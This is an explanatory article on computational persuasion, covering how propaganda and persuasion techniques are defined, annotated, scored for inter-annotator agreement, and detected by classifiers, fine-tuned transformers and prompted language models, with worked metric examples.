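# Computational persuasion: how language technology detects, scores and generates persuasive language

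## What is computational persuasion, and what does it measure?

Computational persuasion is the branch of natural language processing (computer science applied to human language) that deals with attempts to change people's minds. Researchers build systems that find persuasion techniques in text and speech, score how good or convincing an argument is, predict whether a message will persuade someone, and write persuasive messages. They draw on rhetoric, the psychology of attitudes and machine learning. Their tools range from short keyword lists to large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text and can follow instructions and write.

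### Persuasion and its neighbours

Much of the field follows the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe in defining persuasion as "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication", where the other person keeps some measure of freedom. Worthington's *What is Persuasion?* illustrates the parts of this definition with everyday cases. "I persuaded her, but I failed" makes no sense, so success is part of the word's ordinary meaning. Taking a roommate's textbook is not persuading her to lend it. Threatening to evict her unless she lends it is a borderline case, because it is unclear how free she is to refuse.

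O'Keefe's requirement that persuasion succeed is hard to apply in computing, because a system that reads only the text can detect an attempt to persuade but not its outcome. Most systems that look for persuasion in text therefore look for attempts. Other definitions are looser. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) counts any message "intended to shape, reinforce, or change the responses of another", whether or not it works. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) requires success but not intent, defining persuasion as any change in attitude that results from exposure to a communication. An editorial that convinces nobody is persuasive communication for Rogiers and colleagues but not persuasion for O'Keefe.

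An argument gives reasons for a claim. It is one of several means of persuasion, and it can be sound without convincing anyone. Propaganda is defined by its purpose. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues, 2020) starts from a 1938 definition of propaganda as expression that people deliberately design to influence others towards predetermined ends. The survey distinguishes propaganda from disinformation, which is false and meant to harm. Propaganda can use true claims, and its aims can be harmless or even good, so detecting propaganda is different from checking facts.

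Manipulation is harder to define. Philosophers usually distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most definitions into three rough types. The first treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, for instance by staying hidden, but people usually notice when someone is nagging or guilt-tripping them. The second treats it as trickery, which covers Iago's treatment of Othello but also leaves out nagging. The third treats it as pressure short of coercion, though most philosophers who describe it this way claim only that some manipulation works like this. Because there is no agreed definition, anyone who builds a dataset of "manipulative" messages has to choose a theory, knowingly or not.

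Bassi, Fomsgaard and Pereira-Fariña (2024), in *Decoding persuasion*, want detectors that can tell fair persuasion from unfair. They borrow a test from the philosophers Godber and Origgi, which is whether the message respects the audience's ability to think critically and reach its own view. By that test, an emotional appeal can be fair when it accompanies real reasons, while presenting true facts selectively is manipulative. The test is hard to apply to a text alone, because to spot cherry-picked facts, a system would have to know which facts the writer left out.

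### Two older theories

Aristotle held that a speech persuades through the character of the speaker (ethos), the emotional state of the hearer (pathos) or the argument itself (logos). Ethos here means the practical sense, virtue and goodwill that speakers show in the speech, whatever they are like outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* also describes a comparison with medicine that separates skill at persuasion from success. A physician can have a complete grasp of the art without healing every patient, and a rhetorician can see everything persuasive in a case and still fail with a biased or stubborn audience.

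The Elaboration Likelihood Model describes what happens in the audience. Petty and Cacioppo proposed it to explain why nearly every variable, even the expertise of the source, increased persuasion in some experiments, reduced it in others and sometimes had no effect. They argue that people differ in how willing and able they are to think about a message. People who think hard weigh the arguments (the central route), while those who are distracted or uninterested rely on simple cues, such as an attractive speaker or the number of arguments (the peripheral route). Real cases lie on a continuum between the two. Attitudes changed through the central route last longer, resist counter-arguments better and predict behaviour better. If the model is right, the same words can persuade two readers for different reasons, or persuade only one of them.

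### Technique, quality and effect

Developers ask three different things of these systems: which persuasion techniques a text uses, how good or convincing it is, and what it does to the people who read it. An invented leaflet shows how the answers can come apart:

> Every decent parent in Milltown knows the truth: this reckless bypass will send lorries thundering past our children's school. Vote no.

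A persuasion technique is a specific rhetorical device that someone can mark in a text. An annotator (a person who labels texts by written guidelines) marks each stretch of text that uses a technique, called a span. For example, the annotator might mark "every decent parent in Milltown knows" as bandwagon, an appeal to an idea's popularity. "Reckless" and "thundering" are loaded language, and the mention of lorries passing the school is an appeal to fear.

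Argument quality is how well an argument meets stated criteria, such as how well its reasons support its conclusion. The leaflet gives one reason and no evidence about traffic, so a trained rater might score it 2 out of 5. Rated persuasiveness is how convincing readers say the argument is. A panel of residents might give the leaflet 5 out of 7, largely because most of them already dislike the bypass.

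Persuasive effect is the change that the leaflet causes. To measure it, researchers could give the leaflet to 200 residents picked at random from a group of 400, give the other 200 a notice about library hours, and then ask everyone about the bypass. If 62% of the leaflet's readers oppose the road and 61% of the others do, the measured effect is one percentage point, which chance could easily produce. The residents who found the leaflet convincing already mostly agreed with it. Among newcomers with no opinion, the effect might be ten points, even though the leaflet contains the same spans.

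O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, gives the theoretical reason for keeping technique and effect apart. Researchers should define a feature of a message by what is in the message. For example, a text with more words is longer even if readers don't notice the difference. Technique and effect are easier to confuse with fear appeals, because it seems natural to call a fear appeal strong only if it frightens people. But under that definition, researchers could never discover that a strong fear appeal fails to frighten.

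Lists of techniques do not always follow this advice. Da San Martino and colleagues describe appeal to fear as supporting an idea "by instilling fear", and obfuscation as using unclear expressions "to confuse the audience". An annotator cannot observe the fear or the confusion, but can mark wording that people commonly use for such purposes. The label is best read as meaning only that the text contains such wording.

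Ratings and effects are easier to confuse, because they do go together to some extent. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 cases, reports a correlation of .41 between how effective people think a message is and their attitudes. That looks like a licence to test messages by asking readers which one is better. It is weaker than it looks, as a small invented example shows:

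| | Ratings by three readers (out of 7) | Shift towards the message (points) | Average rating | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 4, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Message B | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 2 |

Across all six readers, those who rated their message higher tended to shift further, with a correlation of about .45. But message B shifted its readers twice as far as message A, even though A had the higher rating. A campaign therefore can't use the correlation across readers to decide which message to send.

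In their survey of experiments on LLM persuasion, Rogiers and colleagues list opinion change, behavioural intent and perceived effectiveness as separate measures of success. Among those experiments, Lim and Schmälzle found that readers rated AI-written health messages above human ones when they were not told the source. Costello's team found that conversations with an LLM reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. Both results appear in discussions of how persuasive LLMs are, but Lim and Schmälzle measured what readers thought of the messages, while Costello's team measured changes in what participants believed.

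### Where the labels come from

Nearly all these systems are trained on, or at least tested against, labelled examples. Experts usually label the techniques, which is slow. In one corpus described by Da San Martino and colleagues, professional annotators marked more than 7,000 propaganda snippets in 451 news articles. A faster method is to label a whole news outlet as propagandistic and apply that label to all its articles. One such dataset has 22,580 articles from only 11 sources. The classifier that Rashkin and colleagues trained on it did well only on articles from outlets in its training data, probably because it had learned to recognise the outlets.

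To measure rated persuasiveness, researchers collect judgements from many readers, often crowd workers paid online. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods, in which readers either score each text or choose the more persuasive of two. Choosing is easier because readers do not have to agree on what "4 out of 5" means.

Some labels occur naturally. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to a commenter who changes it. A delta is closer to a measure of persuasive effect than a rating is, because the poster reports the change. But there is no control group, and Bozdag and colleagues warn that the topic, the poster's stubbornness and the forum's norms all influence who gets a delta. They also cite Durmus and Cardie, who found that in religious and political debates, people's prior beliefs often predicted the outcome better than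 the language did.

### Classifiers and how to score them

*Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines classification as assigning a category to an input. A classifier is a program that does this, and a detector is a classifier that identifies whether a text contains persuasion, or which techniques it uses. Developers commonly make a detector from a language model in one of two ways. In fine-tuning, they take a model already trained on general text and train it further on labelled examples of the task, say 2,000 sentences marked "loaded" or "not loaded". In the zero-shot approach, they give an LLM a written instruction but no labelled examples. The instruction might define loaded language and ask for a yes or no answer.

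Suppose that 100 sentences include 30 with loaded language. A detector flags 20 sentences, and 15 of those flags are right. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 15/20 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of loaded sentences that it finds, is 15/30 = 0.50. The F1 score combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / 1.25 = 0.60

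Accuracy would be misleading here, because a program that never flags anything would label 70 of the 100 sentences correctly while finding no loaded language.

These scores treat the labels as the truth, so it matters whether people agree on them. Let two annotators read the same 100 sentences. Both mark 20 as loaded, both leave 60 unmarked, and each marks 10 that the other does not. They agree on 80%, but some of that is luck. Each marks 30% of the sentences, so by chance alone they would both mark 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and both pass over 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which makes 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa takes the observed agreement p_o and the chance agreement p_e and asks how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

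κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar coefficient, can also handle more than two annotators. Low agreement affects how a detector's score should be interpreted. If one annotator's labels were treated as the truth and the other annotator as the detector, precision and recall would both be 20/30, so a careful human would get an F1 of only 0.67. The program's 0.60 looks much better compared with that score than with a perfect 1.

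### From word lists to language models

The oldest text classifiers were handwritten rules. Ross (2025), in lecture slides, gives the example of treating any message that mentions Viagra or Cialis as spam, and notes that such rules are expensive to maintain and miss a lot. The next models learned weights for features a researcher had chosen, such as punctuation, sentence length or emotional vocabulary. Troiano and colleagues used this approach to detect exaggeration, and Bassi and colleagues report that their best model was logistic regression, one of the simplest and easiest to inspect, with an F1 of 0.76. Researchers then turned to neural networks that learn their own features from text, later fine-tuned large pre-trained models, and now often prompt an LLM. Each step let systems handle subtler material, including the structure of an argument, but made it harder to explain why a system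 flagged a sentence. This is a serious drawback if a government or a platform acts on the flag.

LLMs also allow the same system to generate and judge persuasion, so Bozdag and colleagues divide the field by the role the AI plays. As persuader, it writes messages or holds conversations to influence people or other AI systems. As persuadee, it is the target of persuasion, as when a user tries to talk it out of its safety rules or a researcher uses it to simulate a human reader. As judge, it identifies persuasive techniques, scores the strength of arguments and assesses whether an exchange changed anyone's mind. An LLM that can identify every technique in the Milltown leaflet may still be unable to predict how the leaflet's readers will vote.

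## Which persuasion techniques are labelled, and do annotators agree?

Published lists of propaganda techniques have always differed in length. Miller named seven in 1939, Weston's more recent list has at least 24, and Wikipedia discussed 69 in May 2019. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) attributed the differences mainly to authors ignoring some techniques or defining one so broadly that it includes another. They chose 18 for their corpus of news articles, and most of the lists that computer scientists now use derive from theirs.

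"Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles" includes only techniques that an annotator could recognise from the article alone. It therefore leaves out card stacking, the selective use of facts, so a model trained on its labels can't learn to detect that technique.

### From 18 techniques to 25

Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News*, extended the list to 23 techniques and sorted them into six categories. The five additions were questioning the reputation, appeal to hypocrisy, appeal to values, appeal to time and consequential oversimplification (often called a slippery slope). They also changed what some existing labels cover. In the 2019 list, whataboutism covered both accusing an opponent of hypocrisy and changing the subject. The new list labels the accusation as appeal to hypocrisy and keeps whataboutism for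 the change of subject. However, the new list's short definition of whataboutism still describes a charge of hypocrisy, so anyone relying on it would struggle to tell the two labels apart.

*SemEval-2023 Task 3* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition in nine languages that adopted the 23 techniques as its standard. *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) added false equivalence and appeal to pity, making 25, for a later competition on parliamentary debates and social media in five Slavic languages. *ProBel* (2026) still uses the list of 23, which it applies to Arabic and English.

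The table shows all 25, with invented examples about the Milltown bypass.

| Category | What the text does | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Targets a person or group instead of the topic | Name calling, guilt by association, casting doubt, appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation | Appeal to hypocrisy: "The councillor who wants fewer cars drives to work every day." |
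| Justification | Supports a claim with an appeal | Flag-waving, appeals to authority, popularity, values, and fear or prejudice | Appeal to authority: "The chief constable backs the bypass, so it must be safe." |
| Simplification | Makes causes, consequences or choices look simpler than they are | Causal oversimplification, consequential oversimplification, false dilemma, false equivalence | False dilemma: "Either we build this road or the town dies." |
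| Distraction | Draws attention away from the topic | Strawman, red herring, whataboutism, appeal to pity | Red herring: "You ask what the road will cost, but have you seen our new library?" |
| Call | Urges people to act or think in a certain way | Slogans, conversation killer, appeal to time | Conversation killer: "You can't stop progress." |
| Manipulative wording | Uses emotive, vague or exaggerated language | Loaded language, obfuscation, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition | Loaded language: "this *reckless* bypass" |

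Sound reasoning can also be labelled as a persuasion technique. Citing a real expert, for example, counts as an appeal to authority if the writer relies on the expert's standing to justify a claim. The distinctions between some labels are fine. Casting doubt concerns someone's competence or credibility, while questioning the reputation concerns their moral character. "Freedom" is an appeal to values when the writer uses it as a reason, but loaded language when the writer only uses it to describe something.

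### Lists made for other purposes

Researchers who study conversations label different techniques from those who study news. Wang and colleagues built PersuasionForGood, a set of dialogues about donating to charity, and listed ten strategies, according to Bozdag and colleagues. Some of the labels, such as "donation information", make little sense outside fundraising. Chen and Yang proposed eight more general strategies. Zeng and colleagues listed 40, grouped them under 13 headings and separated ethical from unethical ones. Their list includes logical appeal, such as telling smokers about their risk of lung cancer. The news list has no label for giving a good reason. It is meant to help readers notice questionable rhetoric, whereas a dialogue list has to cover whatever a persuader might say.

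Other lists are based on Aristotle's ethos, pathos and logos. Pauli and colleagues treat undesirable persuasion as a misuse of these appeals. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) sorts fallacies under the same three headings and defines a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. It therefore leaves out flag-waving and repetition, which it classes as rhetorical devices. It also places the appeal to popularity under ethos, as a fallacy of credibility, while the news list treats it as a form of justification.

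Some of these differences are only in name. Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, collected 41 fallacies from earlier work and merged them into 20 after a trial. But *CoCoLoFa* (2024) warns that datasets sometimes define the same name differently, so merging by name alone is unsafe. Bozdag and colleagues conclude that the field has no unified list because each list depends heavily on its context. A list that covered fundraising, news and formal fallacies would probably be too long to use, an objection Helwe and colleagues make to an existing catalogue of 232 fallacies.

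### How annotators labelled the 2023 news corpus

Piskorski and colleagues used the 23 techniques to label about 37,600 spans in 1,612 articles, written in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian. The English articles come from the 2019 corpus, with slightly modified labels. The others date from 2020 to mid-2022 and cover subjects such as COVID-19, abortion and the war in Ukraine. *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation* (Stefanovitch and Piskorski, 2023) gives an unusually frank account of the annotation.

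About 40 people annotated the texts, all native or near-native speakers of the language they worked in. Most were media analysts or linguists, and about 80% had annotated similar texts before. They read 60 pages of guidelines, did multiple-choice exercises and practised on sample documents. They were instructed to mark the shortest passage that showed a technique and to leave doubtful cases unmarked. They also had to ignore their own opinions, use no outside knowledge and not confuse the task with fact-checking.

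At least two annotators labelled each article independently, and the organisers sent each pair weekly reports on their differences. The labels were then curated in two rounds. In the first, the annotators met a more experienced colleague, the curator, to merge spans that only one of them had marked and to settle conflicting labels. In the second, curators searched the whole corpus for inconsistencies, for example by sorting the snippets alphabetically to find similar wording with different labels. Because time was short, curators in every language except German and Polish skipped attack on reputation and manipulative wording in this second round. These categories contain name calling and loaded language, which together make up nearly half of all the labels.

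### How far they agreed

Before curation, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.342, well below the usual recommended minimum of 0.667. The stronger annotators reached 0.415 among themselves and the weaker ones 0.250. Two annotators who later became curators reached 0.588. Stefanovitch and Piskorski use that figure as a rough guide to the consistency of the finished corpus, because they expect people to be at least as consistent when curating as when annotating. This is plausible, but the figure comes from only two people working in Italian.

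Stefanovitch and Piskorski also tried to measure consistency after curation. They used a language model to find pairs of labelled snippets with similar meanings, in any of the languages, and counted how often both snippets had the same label. The share rose only from 0.567 after the first round to 0.574 after the second. Without loaded language and name calling, it rose from 0.323 to 0.346. These shares understate consistency because the model often paired unrelated texts, which accounted for 237 of the 502 apparent conflicts that the researchers checked. Even so, the figures are little evidence that curation removed most of the inconsistency.

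The 2019 corpus had the same problem. Da San Martino and colleagues measured agreement with gamma, a coefficient that accounts for both the position and the label of each span. Their two pairs of annotators scored 0.30 and 0.34 on position alone, and 0.24 and 0.28 on position and label together. *ProBel* reports higher gamma values, 0.546 for Arabic and 0.535 for English, but these compare individual annotators with the final labels, which is an easier test than comparing annotators with each other.

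Annotators agree much more on whether a whole article is propaganda than on which words make it propaganda. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), pairs of annotators decided whether each of 200 articles was propaganda, and Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for one pair and 0.85 for another.

### Easy labels and hard ones

Stefanovitch and Piskorski also calculated disagreement for each technique. They took the cases where two annotators had marked almost the same span and counted how often the labels differed. These are some of the results:

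| Technique | All annotators | Stronger half | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to hypocrisy | .025 | .033 | .111 |
| Loaded language | .042 | .048 | .089 |
| False dilemma | .400 | .154 | 1.00 |
| Casting doubt | .426 | .286 | .456 |
| Repetition | .444 | .667 | .400 |
| Red herring | .500 | .600 | 1.00 |
| Whataboutism | .500 | .500 | 1.00 |

These percentages make loaded language look easier to label than it is. They leave out cases where one annotator marks a word such as "reckless" and the other does not. They also do not correct for chance, and loaded language is so common that two annotators will often both choose it by luck. Ramponi and colleagues, whose measure does correct for chance, found below-average agreement on loaded language in Italian tweets (0.44, against 0.54 for all labels). The percentages for rare techniques such as red herring probably rest on a few cases.

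Red herrings are still likely to be hard to annotate. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the most difficult techniques in its 222 documents, along with whataboutism, strawman, false equivalence and obfuscation. An annotator can spot an emotive word in isolation, but to recognise a strawman they have to remember what the opponent actually said, perhaps several paragraphs earlier.

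Agreement also depends on how the list of labels is designed. Doubt had the highest agreement of any label in Ramponi's study but is among the hardest in the 2023 corpus. One likely reason is that Ramponi's team used a single label for doubt, while the 2023 annotators had to separate it from "questioning the reputation".

### Mistakes or differences of opinion?

From their meetings with annotators, Stefanovitch and Piskorski identified several causes of disagreement:

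- Some annotators refused to label an appeal to authority or values because they did not personally recognise the authority or share the value. The guidelines say that this is irrelevant.
- Some did not realise that "nobody supports this" counts as an appeal to popularity.
- Others took the word "simplification" literally and marked anything that seemed too simple, instead of looking for the patterns of reasoning in the guidelines.
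- Media analysts drew on their background knowledge or mixed up technique labelling with fact-checking.
- Cultural differences affected what people heard as loaded language or name calling.

Only the last of these is a real difference in perception. The researchers conclude that, for most techniques, disagreement came mainly from professional habits and departures from the guidelines. Helwe and colleagues, by contrast, consider labelling fallacies inherently subjective. One of their examples is an argument that a candidate will win the next primary because he won the last one. An annotator could reasonably call this false causality, because one result does not cause the other. Another could just as reasonably call it causal oversimplification, because winning does bring publicity, which may help the candidate win again.

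Some of their other examples are weaker. They say that "use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19" is a plausible warning to one reader and an appeal to fear to another who knows that the virus does not spread that way. The 2023 guidelines would settle this case because they forbid annotators to use outside knowledge. Such a rule makes labels more consistent, but it also turns some differences of judgement into errors. With 60 pages of rules, much of what looks like carelessness may be a difference of judgement like this one.

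The best evidence that annotators simply make mistakes comes from the 2019 corpus. In the first stage, annotators marked 11,122 spans that their partners had not, and 5,921 of these (53%) went into the final version after discussion. Apparently, then, one of the two annotators had missed roughly four-fifths of the 7,485 spans in the finished corpus. The false dilemma label provides further evidence, since the weaker annotators never agreed on it while the stronger ones disagreed only 15% of the time. Training would therefore probably help.

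Carelessness is a poor explanation for the pattern of disagreement. If mistakes caused all of it, stronger annotators should agree better on every technique, but for 13 of the 23 they disagreed with each other more than the full group did, or more than the weaker half did. Many of these gaps are small, and the researchers attribute the high disagreement on repetition to an inconsistent definition.

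Ramponi and colleagues tested more directly whether most disagreement is error. Two experts labelled 1,440 posts in five rounds and discussed their differences after each round. They corrected slips and misunderstandings but kept any disagreement that both still thought reasonable. Their agreement after discussion, measured by gamma, stayed between 0.6 and 0.7 in every round. It should have approached 1 if most disagreement were error. Discussion made less difference in later rounds, which suggests that the experts were making fewer mistakes while their real disagreements remained. However, the same two experts decided what counted as a mistake, so a more accommodating pair might have scored higher.

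Studies of related tasks also suggest that not all disagreement is error. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) notes low to moderate agreement on argument quality even among the experts who devised the criteria, who are unlikely to have misunderstood them. In *ARGUS* (2026), seven annotators judged whether online comments told a story. They fell into two groups based on how often they agreed with each other, which would be unlikely if the disagreement were random. Applying the same analysis to persuasion techniques would help to separate lasting differences of opinion from slips.

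On this evidence, Stefanovitch and Piskorski are probably right that many of their disagreements were avoidable, but their data can't support "mainly", because they relied on discussions with annotators and did not count how many disagreements had each cause. They also acknowledge some "intrinsic subjectivity" in the corpus. Better training would raise alpha above 0.342, but the experience of Ramponi's experts suggests that alpha would stay well below 1.

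### What this means for a detector's score

When a detector's output differs from the curated labels, the detector may be wrong, or it may have found a span the annotators missed or chosen another reasonable label. Suppose it flags 100 spans and 60 match the corpus, for a precision of 0.60. If curators reviewed the other 40 and accepted 15, precision would be 0.75. In 2019, one annotator often missed spans that the other marked, so there must be others that both missed, and cases like these are likely.

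Alpha does not translate into a maximum F1. The 0.342 describes the labels before curation, while detectors learn from the curated version. Three curators handled most of that version, and a model can learn their habits. It could then match the corpus labels better than a new human annotator would, without being any better at recognising persuasion. Piskorski and colleagues expect models to learn the subjectivity in their data. Casting doubt may be an example, since it is one of the harder labels for people, yet detectors get some of their best F1 scores on it.

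Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, compared two ways of labelling tweets about the war in Ukraine. Their own scheme classifies a message by its intent, such as shifting blame. Annotator agreement on it was 0.308 (alpha), and annotators often disagreed because several intents were plausible at once. Agreement was 0.594 on a technique-based scheme from *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025). Models scored higher on the technique-based scheme in most comparisons. The researchers call this advantage consistent, but the best weighted F1 score, 0.685, came from the intent-based scheme.

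One solution, used by Helwe and colleagues, is an answer key that gives each span a set of acceptable labels and can mark a span as optional. Suppose the argument about the primary takes up two sentences and the key accepts either false causality or causal oversimplification. A detector that marks only the second sentence, as causal oversimplification, gets a precision of 1 because everything it marked is acceptable. Its recall is 0.5 because it found half of the span, so its F1 is 0.67. If the key accepted only false causality, the detector would score 0.

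Ramponi and colleagues instead keep each expert's labels as a separate answer key and average the detector's scores across them. Either method scores reasonable labels more fairly, but the scores are not comparable with those from a corpus that allows only one answer, because a more lenient key can raise a score without any improvement in the detector.

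## How do systems find persuasion techniques in text?

A detector's score also depends on how much it has to find. Researchers set three main tasks. In presence detection, a system decides whether a sentence or paragraph contains any persuasion technique at all. In technique classification, it names the techniques. In span detection, it also marks where each one begins and ends. The main sentence of the Milltown leaflet shows the difference:

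> Every decent parent in Milltown knows the truth: this reckless bypass will send lorries thundering past our children's school.

In the Milltown example, a presence detection system only has to answer "yes". A classification system should name the techniques: appeal to popularity, loaded language and appeal to fear. A span detection system also has to mark the words where each technique appears, such as "every decent parent in Milltown knows" for the appeal to popularity.

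Competition organisers sometimes make classification easier by telling systems which passages contain a technique. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which systems received passages that annotators had already marked and chose one of 14 techniques for each. Such a system can confuse two techniques, but it can't mistake ordinary text for a technique, because every passage it receives contains one.

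### Micro and macro F1

A system that looks for 25 techniques has 25 F1 scores, and researchers combine them in two ways. Macro F1 is the plain average, so every technique counts equally. Micro F1 pools the hits, false alarms and misses for all techniques and calculates one score from the totals, so common techniques count for more. In terms of these counts, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

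Suppose a system looks for one common technique and one rare one:

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common technique | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Rare technique | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Micro (pooled counts) | 80 | 20 | 25 | 0.78 |
| Macro (average of the two scores) | | | | 0.40 |

Suppose a system has an F1 of 0.80 on a common persuasion technique but finds none of the five cases of a rare one. Its micro F1, which pools the cases of both techniques, could still be almost 0.80. Loaded language and name calling make up nearly half the labels in the 2023 news corpus, so a good micro F1 there may mean only that a system handles those two well. Macro F1, which averages the scores for each technique, would be only 0.40 in this example, but it is less stable. If the system found one of the five rare cases, macro F1 would rise to 0.57, while micro F1 would rise by less than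 0.01.

### Linear classifiers: counting strings of letters

The simplest method still in use classifies text by short strings of characters, without considering meaning. Piskorski and colleagues used it as a benchmark for other methods on their 2026 Slavic corpus. Their program extracts every string of three to five characters from each passage, so "reckless" yields "rec", "eckl" and "kless", among others. A linear support vector machine learns a weight for each string and each technique. To label a new passage, it adds up the weights of the passage's strings for each technique and picks the technique with the highest total. Strings shorter than a word are useful in Slavic languages, where the same word takes many endings.

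The classifier received only spans that annotators had already marked, but its macro F1 was still only 0.19 for Bulgarian, 0.18 for Polish and 0.04 for Russian, with micro F1 of 0.34, 0.35 and 0.11. It did best on techniques marked by particular words, such as loaded language (0.60 in Bulgarian and 0.68 in Polish). It also scored 0.59 on repetition in both languages, which is odd because it classified each span without the surrounding text. One possible explanation is that annotators mark each occurrence of a repeated phrase, so copies end up in both the training and the test data.

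### Fine-tuned transformers: one output per technique

A transformer is a neural network that represents each word in the light of the words around it, so "sick" gets one representation in "sick children" and another in "this sick regime". Most competitors since 2020 have fine-tuned one. Hromadka, Smolen and colleagues (2023), in *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3*, describe a fairly plain version that came first in six of that competition's nine languages. It works as follows:

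1. The system feeds a paragraph to XLM-RoBERTa, a transformer that has already learned from text in many languages.
2. An added final layer turns the result into 23 outputs, one for each technique.
3. Each output becomes a separate probability. The probabilities need not add up to 1, because a paragraph can use several techniques or none.
4. The system reports every technique whose probability is above a threshold.

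The choice of threshold strongly affects which techniques a system reports. Suppose the outputs for the Milltown sentence are 0.91 for loaded language, 0.42 for appeal to fear, 0.31 for appeal to popularity and 0.04 for red herring. A threshold of 0.5 would report only loaded language, while 0.3 would report all three correct techniques. Hromadka's team found that 0.29 worked best, raising micro F1 from 0.45 to 0.49 and macro F1 from 0.22 to 0.27 on the development data compared with the untuned system. For languages with no training data, the best threshold was 0.25, because the model's confidence was lower.

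A developer can also set a separate threshold for each technique. Hromadka and colleagues chose not to, because they expected thresholds tuned to a handful of examples to fail on new text. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights sentences containing any of the 23 techniques and lets the user adjust the threshold with a slider. The tool's classifier averages a micro F1 of 0.42 and a macro F1 of 0.24 over nine languages.

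In 2023, the large version of XLM-RoBERTa also scored higher than the smaller one, with a micro F1 of 0.45 against 0.34. Training one model on all six languages worked better than translating everything into English first, which scored 0.40, possibly because translation changes the wording that many techniques depend on. Cleaning punctuation and replacing web links with placeholders made almost no difference.

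### Token tagging: marking the exact words

To find spans, developers usually have a transformer label every token, which is a word or part of a word. A common scheme uses B for the first token of a span, I for the rest of the span and O for anything outside a span. In the Milltown sentence, "Every" would get B, each word of "decent parent in Milltown knows" would get I, and both words of "the truth" would get O. The program then joins neighbouring tagged tokens into spans. Many systems add a layer that scores the whole sequence of tags, which makes invalid sequences, such as an I straight after an O, less likely.

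The team from Hitachi won the 2020 span task with a combination of several such taggers. They trained each tagger to find spans and, at the same time, to name the technique of each token and decide whether the sentence contained propaganda. Hitachi's F1 for finding propaganda spans, without naming the technique, was 0.52, with precision of 0.57 and recall of 0.47. The runner-up, ApplicaAI, trained a tagger on the corpus, used it to label 500,000 more sentences, and retrained it on both sets. The organisers later found a bug in the scoring software, though Da San Martino and colleagues report that fixing it hardly changed the ranking.

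Four years later, another competition required systems to find the spans and name the techniques too. In *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Persuasion Techniques*, Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2024) explain how they gave credit for near misses, since even annotators who agree on a technique often mark slightly different words. A prediction with the right label gets full credit if it covers at least half of the annotated span and is no more than twice as long. If the annotated span is "every decent parent in Milltown knows" (37 characters), a system that marks "decent parent in Milltown" (25 characters) gets full credit, and one that marks "decent parent" (13 characters) gets 13/37, or 0.35. Marking the whole 126-character sentence gets only 37/126, or 0.29, so a system can't score well by highlighting everything.

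Even with this allowance, the best competing team's micro F1 was 0.09 in English, 0.11 in Bulgarian and Portuguese, 0.12 in Slovene and 0.30 in Arabic. The Arabic result is less impressive than it looks because loaded language made up 61% of the Arabic labels, and the same system's macro F1 was 0.08.

Only two teams took part, and their entries may have been weak, but the organisers' own classifier also scored low. Its micro F1 on the 2024 spans was between 0.03 and 0.15, although it ranks between first and third on the 2023 paragraphs in six languages. Part of that drop comes from the lack of training data for four of the five languages. But the classifier scored only 0.08 in English, which did have training data. Disagreement among the annotators, which was greatest for English, may be part of the reason.

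### Prompting a large language model

Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026, *Unmasking Propaganda*) ran a zero-shot test in October 2026, giving a range of LLMs whole articles from the 2020 corpus and asking which of the 14 techniques each article contained. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an F1 of 0.636, against 0.632 for the best fine-tuned transformer. Asking for explanations as well did not reliably help. For GPT-4.1, it raised recall from 0.71 to 0.95 but cut precision from 0.54 to 0.37, perhaps because a model asked to justify each label can easily produce justifications for too many.

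Creanga and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.636 for Gemini and present it as an improvement on the 2020 winner's 0.62. The figure is probably a micro F1, because Gemini's scores on the 14 techniques average only about 0.52. The comparison is also doubtful, because the 2020 systems had to identify the technique in a particular passage, while the LLMs only had to detect whether a technique occurred anywhere in a long article. Loaded language, for example, is so common that "yes" is usually right, and Gemini scored 0.94 on it.

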